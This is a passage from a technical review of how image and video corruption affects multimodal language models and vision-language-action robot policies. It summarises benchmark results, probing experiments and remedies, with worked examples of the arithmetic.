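Low bitrates reduce accuracy most on questions about detail. *Chat with AI* (2025) compressed videos to 200 kilobits a second and found that only 8% of answers went from right to wrong. Most of the questions were about coarse content, such as what a player was doing. Counting the spectators would have needed a sharper picture. *Artic* (2026) therefore built a benchmark using only questions that a model answered correctly on the original video and incorrectly at 200 kilobits a second. The benchmark is useful for comparing ways to send video, but it can't show how often a low bitrate causes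 errors.

### When two of eight frames are damaged

A model that samples an eight-second clip once a second receives eight frames. If the video has a keyframe every two seconds, one damaged keyframe can corrupt two neighbouring samples. The table gives the chance that damage to two of the eight frames affects every frame that shows the answer.

| Frames showing the answer | Two random frames damaged | Two neighbouring frames damaged |
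|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 in a row | 4% | 14% |
| 3 or more | 0% | 0% |

Suppose two of a clip's eight frames, chosen at random, are damaged, and that a damaged frame is useless but not misleading. Suppose also that the model is right 80% of the time when it has the evidence and 30% when it has to guess. If only one frame shows the answer, average accuracy falls to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5%, and accuracy on the clips that lost that frame falls to 30%. If at least three frames show the answer, accuracy stays at 80%. A benchmark that consists mostly of questions about lasting features of a scene will therefore show a small average loss, even if the model can only guess when the frames showing a brief event are lost.

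Neighbouring frames can make up for a lost one if they show the same evidence or clues to it. For example, a parked car is still there a second later, and a ball's positions before and after the gap suggest which way it went. But if a warning light flashes only during the lost frame, the neighbouring frames can't replace that evidence.

Neighbouring frames also can't help when they all have the same fault, as with a dirty or unfocused lens. This may be one reason smeared glass and defocus did the most harm in GRAPE-Bench and bit errors the least. It can't be the whole reason, because overexposure also affected every frame and lowered scores by only 5.7 points.

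Liu and colleagues tested the loss of the decisive frames directly by removing those that showed the event in question:

| Model | All frames | Event frames removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 20.7% | 13.0% |

In a separate test of six models, removing the whole video lowered scores by 9.4 to 20.9 points. The losses here were similar, at 7.7 to 15.0 points, so the remaining frames probably helped little on these questions. The benchmark excludes questions that can be answered from the surrounding footage, so these losses are close to a worst case.

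In *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) removed, blacked out, rotated, replaced or repeated one second in the middle of each clip and asked 45 models whether the video showed signs of tampering. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of tampered clips a model caught with the share of its "yes" answers that were correct. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.67. A quarter of the models scored 0.07 or less, so they almost never answered "yes", while another quarter scored about 0.85 or more. Sparse sampling makes the task harder, since a missing second that falls between two sampled frames may leave no visible sign. The test doesn't show whether the models could still answer other questions about the damaged clips.

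### What shuffling the frames can show

Shuffling a video keeps every frame but changes their order. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks after shuffling. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that shuffling sometimes raised scores.

*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) treats a model as more robust if its performance changes less when video frames are dropped or shuffled. In a test on 200 videos with occasional changes of this kind, Gemini 1.5 lost no performance and ranked above the Claude models, which did. The paper suggests that the Claude models may have lost more because they relied more on precise timing, in which case the test penalised them for using the order of events.

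A stable score may also mean that the questions don't require frame order. *ORDO* (2026) uses a strict definition in which two answers require frame order if the same unordered collection of frames is equally likely under either one. For example, a video of a door opening, played backwards, shows the door closing with the same frames. A model that ignores order can't tell the two apart with more than 50% accuracy.

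Models can answer many questions about the order of events from general knowledge, without using the order of the frames. For example, a model can answer that eggs are cracked before they are fried without checking the video. *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (2025) rearranges events to detect this, since a model that relies on general knowledge will describe the usual order instead of the one in the video.

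*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's score on one set of emotion videos went from 0.551 to 0.554 when the frames were shuffled, and calls this definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. The result is not definitive, because a single frame of a face can be enough to identify an emotion. Specialised video networks lost a lot of accuracy on the shuffled videos, which may mean that the order contains useful information that Qwen3-VL missed, or may mean only that those networks cope badly with jerky motion.

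Yang and colleagues' order-sensitive questions are a better test, though some answers change after shuffling just because the input has changed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 28% of right answers changed on order-sensitive questions and 9% on the others, so the model uses order to some extent. Eight of the 12 open models changed none of their right answers on order-sensitive questions that required outside knowledge, such as whether the steps of a repair were in the right sequence. This suggests that these models gave the same answer for every video.

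Liu and colleagues' shuffling test shows that newer models use frame order when the question requires it. Shuffling the frames nearly halved Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at counting repeated events, from 21.4% to 11.0%, and cut Gemma 4 31B's from 17.2% to 8.1%. On questions about whether an event happened, both models scored slightly higher with the frames shuffled.

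## Robot policies tested with degraded camera input

A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters, has the usual parts of a multimodal language model, but its output tokens stand for movements instead of words. An action typically has seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides each number's range into 256 intervals and predicts one interval per number.

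Newer policies such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 generate several actions at a time. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 in simulation with one camera facing the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The policy carried out five actions before using new images, so at 20 actions a second the robot moved for a quarter of a second without visual feedback.

### How errors build up

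Researchers test robot policies in closed-loop trials, in which the robot's movements affect the images that follow, and count completed tasks. They do this because a policy's mistake can affect later images, unlike a wrong answer about a photograph. For example, if blur leads a policy to move the gripper 2 centimetres too far left, the next image shows the gripper in the wrong place, and the policy has to continue from there.

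If a task has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 98% per step, the chance is about 13%.

In practice, a robot's errors are correlated across steps. A dirty lens affects every step, and one mistake can put the robot in a position its training demonstrations never covered, which makes another mistake more likely. The robot can also recover from many errors. For example, a gripper that misses a cup can often try again.

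*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two limits on the extra loss from a policy's mistakes over T steps. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would meet, the extra loss can be as high as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 100, equivalent to a mistake at every step. If one mistake can add at most u to the total loss, the limit is uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself creates. With the same T and ε, and u = 2, the limit is 2.

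Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as robot movements are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that seem easy to control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states that carrying out several actions per prediction can prevent this exponential growth in stable systems. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) adds that the growth depends on the robot's state and the geometry of the task. For example, a small sideways error matters more when inserting a peg than when crossing open space.

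### LIBERO-Plus and its headline drops

LIBERO is a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks on which many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered these tasks in seven ways. They reported that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% when they moved the scene camera or changed the robot's starting position, neither of which damages the image. The table lists some of the changes separately.

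| Policy | Unaltered | Blur and fog | Lighting | Background | Objects added or moved | Scene camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% | 16.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% | 15.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% | 4.3% |
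| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% | 1.1% |

π0, the predecessor of π0.5, lost 15 points to blur and fog but 78 to a moved camera, so an average over all the changes mostly measures something other than image damage. Fei and colleagues call the blur-and-fog category "sensor noise", but it contains four kinds of blur plus fog and no random noise. It therefore can't show how a policy copes with the grain of a low-light camera.

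The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues left out tasks that all or most of their baseline policies could solve, which lowers the scores. π0 scored 53.6% overall in 2025. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% overall for π0.5 and 86.7% on blur and fog, and the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% overall. Policies still score lower on altered tasks than on unaltered ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training.

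### Noise, blur and dirty lenses

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, isolated image damage by applying ImageNet-C corruptions to LIBERO's camera images. These are averages over its four groups of tasks:

| Policy | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 87.2% | 78.9% | 62.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.6% | 86.0% | 74.9% | 58.9% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.2% | 76.9% | 58.3% | 40.3% |
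| OpenVLA | 69.8% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 10.2% |

π0.5 and VLA-Adapter were almost equal on clean images but 22 points apart at severity 5. Three of the four policies lost the largest share of their success on LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks. π0.5 kept 52% of its clean success there at severity 5, compared with 63% to 77% in the other groups. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, although the long tasks may also be harder in other ways.

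How much a robot policy's success falls depends heavily on the type of image corruption. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that π0's success on LIBERO fell from 96.0% to 93.7% under motion blur, 51.4% under Gaussian noise and 20.8% with dead pixels. Changed lighting lowered it by less than 2 points. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks. Its success fell from 90% to 87% under Gaussian noise and 68% with simulated water drops. It fell to 65% with a black square in the centre of the image, which left the edges of the scene intact, and to 2% when thin black lines covered half of the image and cut through nearly every object.

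On a real two-armed robot, noise did far more harm to π0.5 than it did in that simulation. Fu and colleagues ran each of four tasks ten times in each setting. Average success was 82.5% with clean images, 62.5% with oil on the lens, 52.5% with a plastic cover over the lens, and 21% with moderate to strong noise added in software. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes real-robot tests with much weaker noise. Its standard deviation was 5 for one task and 15 for another, because the tasks differed in sensitivity. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues' simulated noise had a standard deviation of 51 on the usual 0–255 scale. A policy's tolerance of noise in simulation is evidently a poor guide to its tolerance on a particular robot.

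### Dark, frozen and delayed cameras

Suh and colleagues compared cameras that went black with cameras that kept sending an old frame. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T in 450 simulated episodes per condition. With the scene camera black from the start, success was 28.9% for π0.5 and 51.6% for GR00T. With the wrist camera black, it was 13.1% and 12.2%. Frozen images were worse. Neither model succeeded in more than 9.3% of episodes with a frozen scene camera or 3.6% with a frozen wrist camera.

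A frozen image starts out correct and becomes more misleading as the robot moves. With a frozen wrist camera, the robot's movement commands pointed in nearly the same direction as those given with clean images for the first 20 steps, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity was about zero.

Success rates also don't measure how dangerously a robot behaves. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when the wrist camera's image was black and in none when it was frozen. The robot displaced other objects in 5.3% of episodes with the black image and 42.7% with the frozen one. Sustained contact forces above 100 newtons occurred in 36% of episodes with the frozen image and in none with the black one.

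Losing a camera can make a real robot fail completely, but which camera matters varies across experiments. On a WidowX arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in 10 of 10 trials with both cameras working, 9 of 10 with the scene camera black, and 5 of 10 with it frozen. Two of the nine successes with the black scene camera involved contact with something other than the target. With the wrist camera black or frozen, π0.5 failed in every trial. A version without readings of the arm's own position also failed every trial with the scene camera black or frozen.

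In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), π0.5 controlled a Franka arm and succeeded in all 10 trials of both a pick-and-place task and a simpler moving task. With the scene camera blacked out, it succeeded in 0 trials of the first task and 1 of the second. When the camera's images were instead delayed by one planning cycle, it succeeded in 2 and 10. The difference from the WidowX result is too large to be chance, but the tasks, robots and training also differed, so either result might not hold on another set-up.

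Much of the loss seems to come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. OpenVLA-OFT scored 95.3% on LIBERO when trained with the scene camera alone, but the two-camera version scored only 15.3% in *LIBERO-VPro* when only the scene camera was left. The scene view therefore contains enough information for nearly all of the tasks, but a policy trained on two views usually fails with that view alone.

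### Policies that repeat memorised motions

Hiding the target object in *LIBERO-VPro* lowered π0.5's success only from 97.2% to 93.4%. Some settings hid only part of the object or hid it for only part of the task, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the policy worked from memory. There is stronger evidence of that from tests that put a different object in the target's usual place. Success fell to 22.3% for π0.5 and 4.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, and the gripper often went to the wrong object. Distractors that only resembled the target lowered success much less. On the Franka arm, when the positions were swapped, π0.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 trials of one task and never in the other.

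Some policies also make little use of the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks hardly changed. When they asked for butter in a scene where the policy had always been trained to pick up alphabet soup, it still picked up the soup. Success rates on unmodified tasks can't reveal this problem, because the policy can infer the task from the scene alone.

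*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports even worse failures, with success rates falling from over 90% to zero and behaviour unchanged by garbled instructions. The second finding needs checking, because *RageVLA* (2026) cites users' reports of bugs in the benchmark, including one that kept a type of altered instruction from reaching the policy. Such a bug would leave behaviour unchanged even in a policy that follows its instructions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a different shortcut, in which the instruction overrides the visual evidence.

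Fei and colleagues found that success fell to nearly zero when all cameras were black, so few policies can be replaying motions blindly. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026), closed-loop control also scored 13 to 43 points higher on LIBERO than replaying motions without feedback. More likely, the policy uses the image to recognize which familiar scene it is in, then moves roughly as it did in training. Such a policy could tolerate blur that hides an object's exact position, as long as the object hasn't moved from where it was in training.

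A stricter test would degrade the image and move the objects at the same time. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials each, and found that it succeeded less often than it would if the two effects were independent. For example, if blur and moved objects each cut success to 80% of its original rate, independent effects would cut it to 64% when combined, and the actual rate would be lower than that.

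### Remedies and their results on real robots

Training a policy on altered scenes makes it more robust to the same kinds of alteration. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 78.6% to 89.3% under blur and fog and from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera. The test used the same kinds of change as the training data, at different settings, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform under other kinds.

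Training on randomly altered input can also make a policy less robust to some corruptions. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 this way, its success rate rose from 51.4% to 64.1% under Gaussian noise but fell from 93.7% to 88.7% under motion blur. Their own method, RobustVLA, favours the alterations that currently raise the training loss most and trains the policy to make the same movement with and without them. It also trains against small errors in the movements themselves. With RobustVLA, success reached 93.8% under noise and 95.5% under motion blur.

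On a real robot arm, with 25 demonstrations per task, RobustVLA beat the best alternative by an average of 65.6 points. Guo and colleagues ran ten trials per task for each of four kinds of disturbance: damaged images, changed lighting, motor interference and misheard instructions. The average covers all four, so it doesn't measure the gain on damaged images alone.

Fu and colleagues changed the projector instead of the training data. Their policy, StableVLA, adds a second path to VLA-Adapter's projector that weakens visual features unrelated to the others, as random noise tends to be. At severity 5 in simulation, success rose from 40.3% to 67.4%. These are the average success rates on their real robot:

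| Camera condition | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Noise (software) | 7.6% | 33.3% | 20.9% |
| Defocus blur (software) | 23.3% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Oil on the lens | 35.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Plastic cover | 20.0% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

StableVLA outperformed VLA-Adapter in every physical test condition, as it had in simulation. Under physical damage, it also lost fewer points than π0.5, but π0.5 still completed more tasks with oil or plastic on the lens. Fu and colleagues' claim that StableVLA surpasses π0.5 under such damage is therefore true only of the size of the drop. Each of these averages is based on 40 trials.

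Cleaning the image before the policy receives it has given mixed results. In simulation, Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues' restoration network raised π0.5's success from 2% to 87% when lines covered half of the image. Under Gaussian noise, it lowered success from 87% to 79%, although the paper lists this result as a recovery. It also lowered the success of SmolVLA, a smaller policy, from 58% to 47% on clean images in another set of tasks. When a black square hid part of the image, the network raised success from 65% to 89%. It may have been able to fill in the square because it had trained on the same tasks and kinds of damage. BYOVLA, an older cleaning method, raised success under visual damage by an average of 4 points in Guo and colleagues' simulated tests, but took about 50 times as long per episode as RobustVLA. On their real robot arm, it failed in much the same ways as π0 without cleaning.

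OpenVLA-OFT scored 25 points higher under blur and fog with a wrist camera than without one. To reduce the harm when a camera fails, Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera in 20% of π0.5's training samples. In simulation, this raised success with a black scene camera from about 22% to 94.7%, and with a frozen one from 2.7% to 53.0%. But one version of the policy, which lacked readings of the arm's position, hit the wrong things more often after this training. With a frozen wrist camera, the share of steps in which the robot touched something other than its target rose from 5.9% to 10.0%.

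*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) applies a related training method to six tasks on a real robot, but simulates camera loss by hiding visual tokens in software. Studies of moved cameras more often make the change physically. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), training for consistent movements across viewpoints increased successes with new camera positions from 5 to 14 of 30 trials on the hardest task. For physical damage to the image itself, Fu and colleagues' oil and plastic trials are the most direct evidence that a remedy developed in simulation also works on a robot.

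## Tracing errors to the vision encoder or the language model

When a multimodal language model misreads a blurred sign, its vision encoder may have lost the letters, or its language model may have failed to use partial information about them in the visual tokens. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More training of the language model can't recover letters that the visual tokens no longer represent, and a better encoder helps little if the language model doesn't use its output.

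### Probes, swaps and patches

Linear probes, the simple classifiers that Ben-Levi and colleagues used to look for mirages, can also show what an encoder's output contains. If a probe can tell dogs from cats using that output, the output contains the distinction in an easily readable form, though the language model may still not use it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

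In a component swap, researchers replace one part of the model, usually the encoder, and test the model again. A change in accuracy shows that the part matters. But a new encoder needs a projector trained to match it and may produce a different number of tokens, so the swap rarely changes only one thing.

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. Researchers save the internal vectors from a run on the clean image, then overwrite the vectors at one location during a run on the corrupted image. They often measure the result by the answer margin M, the model's score for the right option minus its average score for the wrong ones:

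share repaired = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

If corruption lowers the margin from 4 to −2 and the patch raises it to 1, the patch has repaired half of the damage.

Patching alone can't show whether the vision encoder or the language model is at fault. The corruption reaches the language model only through the visual tokens, so replacing all of them with clean ones will restore the clean answer even if a better language model could have answered from the corrupted tokens. Some studies also bypass the encoder. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, adds noise directly to the visual tokens, so it can't show how an encoder handles a noisy photograph.

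### Probes at three points in the model

Chandhok and colleagues placed probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, and also scored the written answers. They used photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard object-recognition dataset, with four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow. Each cell gives accuracy on the original images, then average accuracy on the corrupted ones.

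| Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 / 90.8 | 95.8 / 89.3 | 91.0 / 87.7 | 90.2 / 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 / 89.7 | 96.6 / 88.2 | 94.1 / 87.3 | 94.1 / 87.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 / 95.3 | 98.6 / 95.9 | 95.0 / 90.5 | 70.0 / 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 / 95.2 | 99.0 / 95.4 | 57.6 / 57.5 | 38.0 / 38.2 |

In the two LLaVA models, probe accuracy fell most at the projector, which Chandhok and colleagues take as a sign of a weakness there. The evidence for that is thin, because the projector added less than a point to the loss in each model. The encoder probes had already lost 6.0 and 7.6 points, and the projector probes lost 6.5 and 8.4.

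The written answers lost the least accuracy. Chandhok and colleagues warn that the language model only appears robust, because it was already using less of the visual information before the images were corrupted. The clearest example is BLIP-2, which got most of the questions wrong even on the original images. InstructBLIP is an exception to the pattern, since its language-model probe lost 4.5 points, more than its encoder probe.

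On undamaged images, the probes often did far better than the written answers. LLaVA-1.5 named dog breeds correctly 19.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a probe on its encoder. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports a similar gap for simple shapes. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that probes could read the positions of points in a chart perfectly from the encoder but less well from the language model.

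The dog comparison slightly favours the probe, which learned the breeds from labelled examples, while only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned them. The gap therefore shows that the encoder distinguishes the breeds, but the language model may never have learned which vectors go with which names.

Probes can also underestimate an encoder. On questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, the encoder probe scored 50.2% and LLaVA-1.5's written answers scored 63.0%. The language model gets all its visual information from the encoder, and a text-only model scored 25.6%, about chance, so the encoder's output must have contained more information about position than the probe could extract. This is probably because the probe received an average of all the tokens, which loses some of the information about where things are. Chandhok and colleagues, however, blame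 the encoder for the weak results on this task.

### Changing the encoder in LLaVA-1.5

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, argue that researchers blame language priors for too many invented objects. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's questions about whether an object is present, after changing either the image or the encoder:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
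| Noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

Xu and colleagues treat all four changes as causal evidence that the quality of visual features drives these errors. But the noise and shrinking changes are ordinary corruption tests. They show that damaging the image causes errors, which a weak encoder or an inflexible language model could equally explain.

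The swaps are more specific and have smaller effects. The stronger encoder removed about one error in seven. Xu and colleagues tested the swapped encoders only on clean images, so the results don't show whether SigLIP would also have reduced the 10-point loss from noise.

### Test-time adaptation of multimodal language models

Test-time adaptation recovered part of CLIP's lost accuracy on corrupted images. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on three small multimodal language models. The test questions came from RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, and the images were altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5.

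Their method assumes that a corruption moves the encoder's activations in a consistent way. It records the mean and spread of each activation on clean images, estimates the same statistics from the incoming corrupted images, and applies

corrected value = clean mean + (clean spread ÷ corrupted spread) × (value − corrupted mean)

Suppose an activation has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 5 and a spread of 2 on corrupted ones. The correction then changes a corrupted value of 7 to 2 + ½ × (7 − 5) = 3. The correction can differ between positions in the image but is the same for every image.

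| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Basic correction | Weighted correction | Share of loss recovered (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 62.5% | 54.4% | 8.1 | +0.8 | +1.0 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6% | 53.3% | 12.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 | 9% |
| Ovis2-4B | 69.4% | 59.0% | 10.4 | +1.6 | +1.6 | 15% |

The weighted version corrects a layer more strongly when its statistics have drifted further from the clean ones. The basic version harmed Qwen, and the weighted version avoided this mostly by turning the correction off in many layers.

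Most of the gain comes from a few corruptions. The weighted correction raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points under reduced contrast, 3.2 under defocus blur and 2.6 under fog, all of which act smoothly over the whole image. Accuracy hardly changed under pixelation and fell by 1.1 points under JPEG compression.

Piórczyński and colleagues then tested whether a better correction of the same kind would work. Estimating the statistics from the whole test set in advance made almost no difference. They also trained a small neural network on pairs of clean and corrupted tokens, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Even this network recovered at most a quarter of the loss.

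Other simple remedies looked no more promising. Telling the models that the image might be degraded and that they should rely on large shapes and context changed average accuracy by half a point or less in either direction. Some adaptation methods for classifiers make a model more confident in its current answers. Piórczyński and colleagues didn't test one, but they measured how well Qwen's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.68 on clean images and 0.59 under Gaussian noise, so extra confidence would often reinforce a mistake. Multiple-choice questions also make these methods harder to apply, because option A means something different in each question and the model can't build up evidence about it across questions.

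One intervention did work. For 200 questions under Gaussian noise, Piórczyński and colleagues moved each of Qwen's visual tokens part of the way towards its own value on the clean image:

new value = (1 − α) × corrupted value + α × clean value

Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to α at three depths in the encoder and at the projector. Full recovery at α = 1 is guaranteed because every token is then clean, but the results at intermediate values show that a partial correction also helps if it moves each token towards the right target. In practice, the clean image that supplies this target isn't available.

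### Why one correction can't fit every token

Blur hardly changes a patch of clear sky but can erase small print, so the same corruption moves different tokens in different directions. This invented example shows the consequence for two images, with two tokens each and one number per token. Each entry is the change that a corruption causes.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | +3 | −1 | +1 |
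| Image B | −2 | +4 | +1 |

The four tokens change by +1 on average, so the best shared correction subtracts 1 from each. This restores both image averages exactly, but the tokens are still off by +2, −2, −3 and +3, and the sum of their squared errors falls only from 30 to 26. A separate correction for each position lowers it to 25.

Piórczyński and colleagues divided the real changes in the same way, into a part common to all tokens, a part specific to the position, a part specific to the image and a remainder. In the example, these are 4, 1, 0 and 25. In all three models, the remainder was the large majority of the total at every layer they examined. Even at an early layer, the common part was sizeable only for noise and reduced contrast, at up to 30%, and was almost zero for JPEG compression and motion blur.

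A classifier that uses one averaged vector per image avoids most of this problem, because averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens. Piórczyński and colleagues trained a probe on averaged projector outputs to recognise five types of scene, such as an open road or a night drive. Corruption lowered the probe's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and matching the statistics of the averaged vectors raised it to 84.0%. Applying the same kind of correction to individual tokens at the same point recovered essentially none of the accuracy the models had lost on RealWorldQA.

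The drops in Chandhok and colleagues' probes therefore don't necessarily mean that information was lost. A probe trained on clean vectors can fail on corrupted ones simply because the vectors have moved.

However, the contrast between the probe and the models could have two causes. Piórczyński and colleagues emphasise that the probe uses an average while the language model uses every token. But the tasks also differ. A night drive is recognisable from overall darkness and a few lights, while a RealWorldQA question may depend on which way a small arrow points. Matching the statistics can make the type of scene recognisable again without recovering the arrow's direction. The scene labels were also easy for a probe to learn, because they came from grouping the models' own clean vectors. Asking the language models to name the type of scene would help separate the two explanations.

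### How much of the image needs repair

Piórczyński and colleagues replaced random subsets of corrupted tokens with clean ones at the encoder's last layer. Replacing about a third of the tokens recovered half of the lost accuracy. Choosing the tokens with the largest or most variable clean activations did no better than choosing at random. The researchers conclude that the damage is not confined to a small part of the image.

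Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on the clean image but wrongly on the corrupted one, then restored image tokens in order of their estimated effect on the answer. In four models with encoders, restoring 12 to 23 tokens was enough to recover half of the answers that a full repair recovered. For LLaVA-1.5, the figure was about 15 of 576 tokens.

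The two results are compatible, because when Bhutani and colleagues chose tokens at random, LLaVA-1.5 needed about 127 of them, or 22%, which is not far from a third. Corruption damages tokens all over the image, but a given question depends on only a few. Finding those few required the clean image and the model's answer to it, so the ranking is useful for research but can't be used to repair corrupted photographs in practice.

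Bhutani and colleagues also found that restoring image tokens stops working partway through the language model. Across seven models, restoring all the image tokens brought back 92% to 100% of the answers at the first layer tested, but at most 2% at the last. By then the model had copied the information needed to answer into the question tokens, and restoring those brought back nearly every answer. Image repairs lost half their effect by about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4, the earliest and latest of the models.

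In the five models probed, probes on the image tokens at the deepest layer kept 79% to 89% of their clean accuracy, although restoring those same tokens changed almost no answers. This is direct evidence that a model can contain information that a probe can read but that no longer affects the model's answers.

### The case against the encoder

Image corruption affects the language model only through the vision encoder, and the language model can't always recover information the encoder loses. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision's language model refined the visual information from its encoder but still did worse than the original SigLIP encoder on three of six visual tasks.

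Bhutani and colleagues cleaned noisy images with Restormer, a restoration network that doesn't use the clean original. This corrected 26 of the 46 answers that clean tokens could repair in LLaVA-1.5, and 47 of 67 in Qwen2-VL. Restormer may have guessed some of the detail from what it learned about clean photographs, but the result still suggests that noisy images often contain enough evidence for an answer and that the encoder fails to extract it. Restormer also uses the surrounding image to repair each part, which the shared corrections couldn't do.

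No single part of the encoder seems to be responsible. When Piórczyński and colleagues patched one attention or feed-forward module at a time, almost none recovered more than about half of the lost margin. The one exception was a module at the end of Ovis2's encoder, which carries most of the visual signal anyway. The most effective places to patch also differed between the models.

### The case against the language model

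*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) estimates how often a model answers wrongly even though its visual tokens contain evidence for the right answer. The questions concerned the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 ordinary photographs. A probe converts each visual token into a ranking of words and checks, for instance, whether "red" ranks above other colours in the region marked as a traffic light. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

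A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so they also calculated a lower limit:

lower limit = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (share with none found after weakening the evidence)

Researchers can weaken the evidence by blurring or covering the object. If the probe finds nothing in 20% of errors normally and in 80% after blurring, the limit is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75%. The actual limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These limits assume that the probe behaves on weakened images much as it does when the evidence is truly missing. The marked box also gives the probe the traffic light's location, which the model has to find itself.

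Language priors are one explanation for the unused evidence. If most traffic lights in the training text are green, the model may write "green" even though its visual tokens indicate red. *ClearSight* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 combines image and text mainly in layers 8 to 15, where it gives the image much less attention than the instructions. Strengthening attention to the image in these layers raised POPE scores by about 3%, close to the 2.2 points Xu and colleagues gained from a stronger encoder. POPE results therefore support both explanations about equally.

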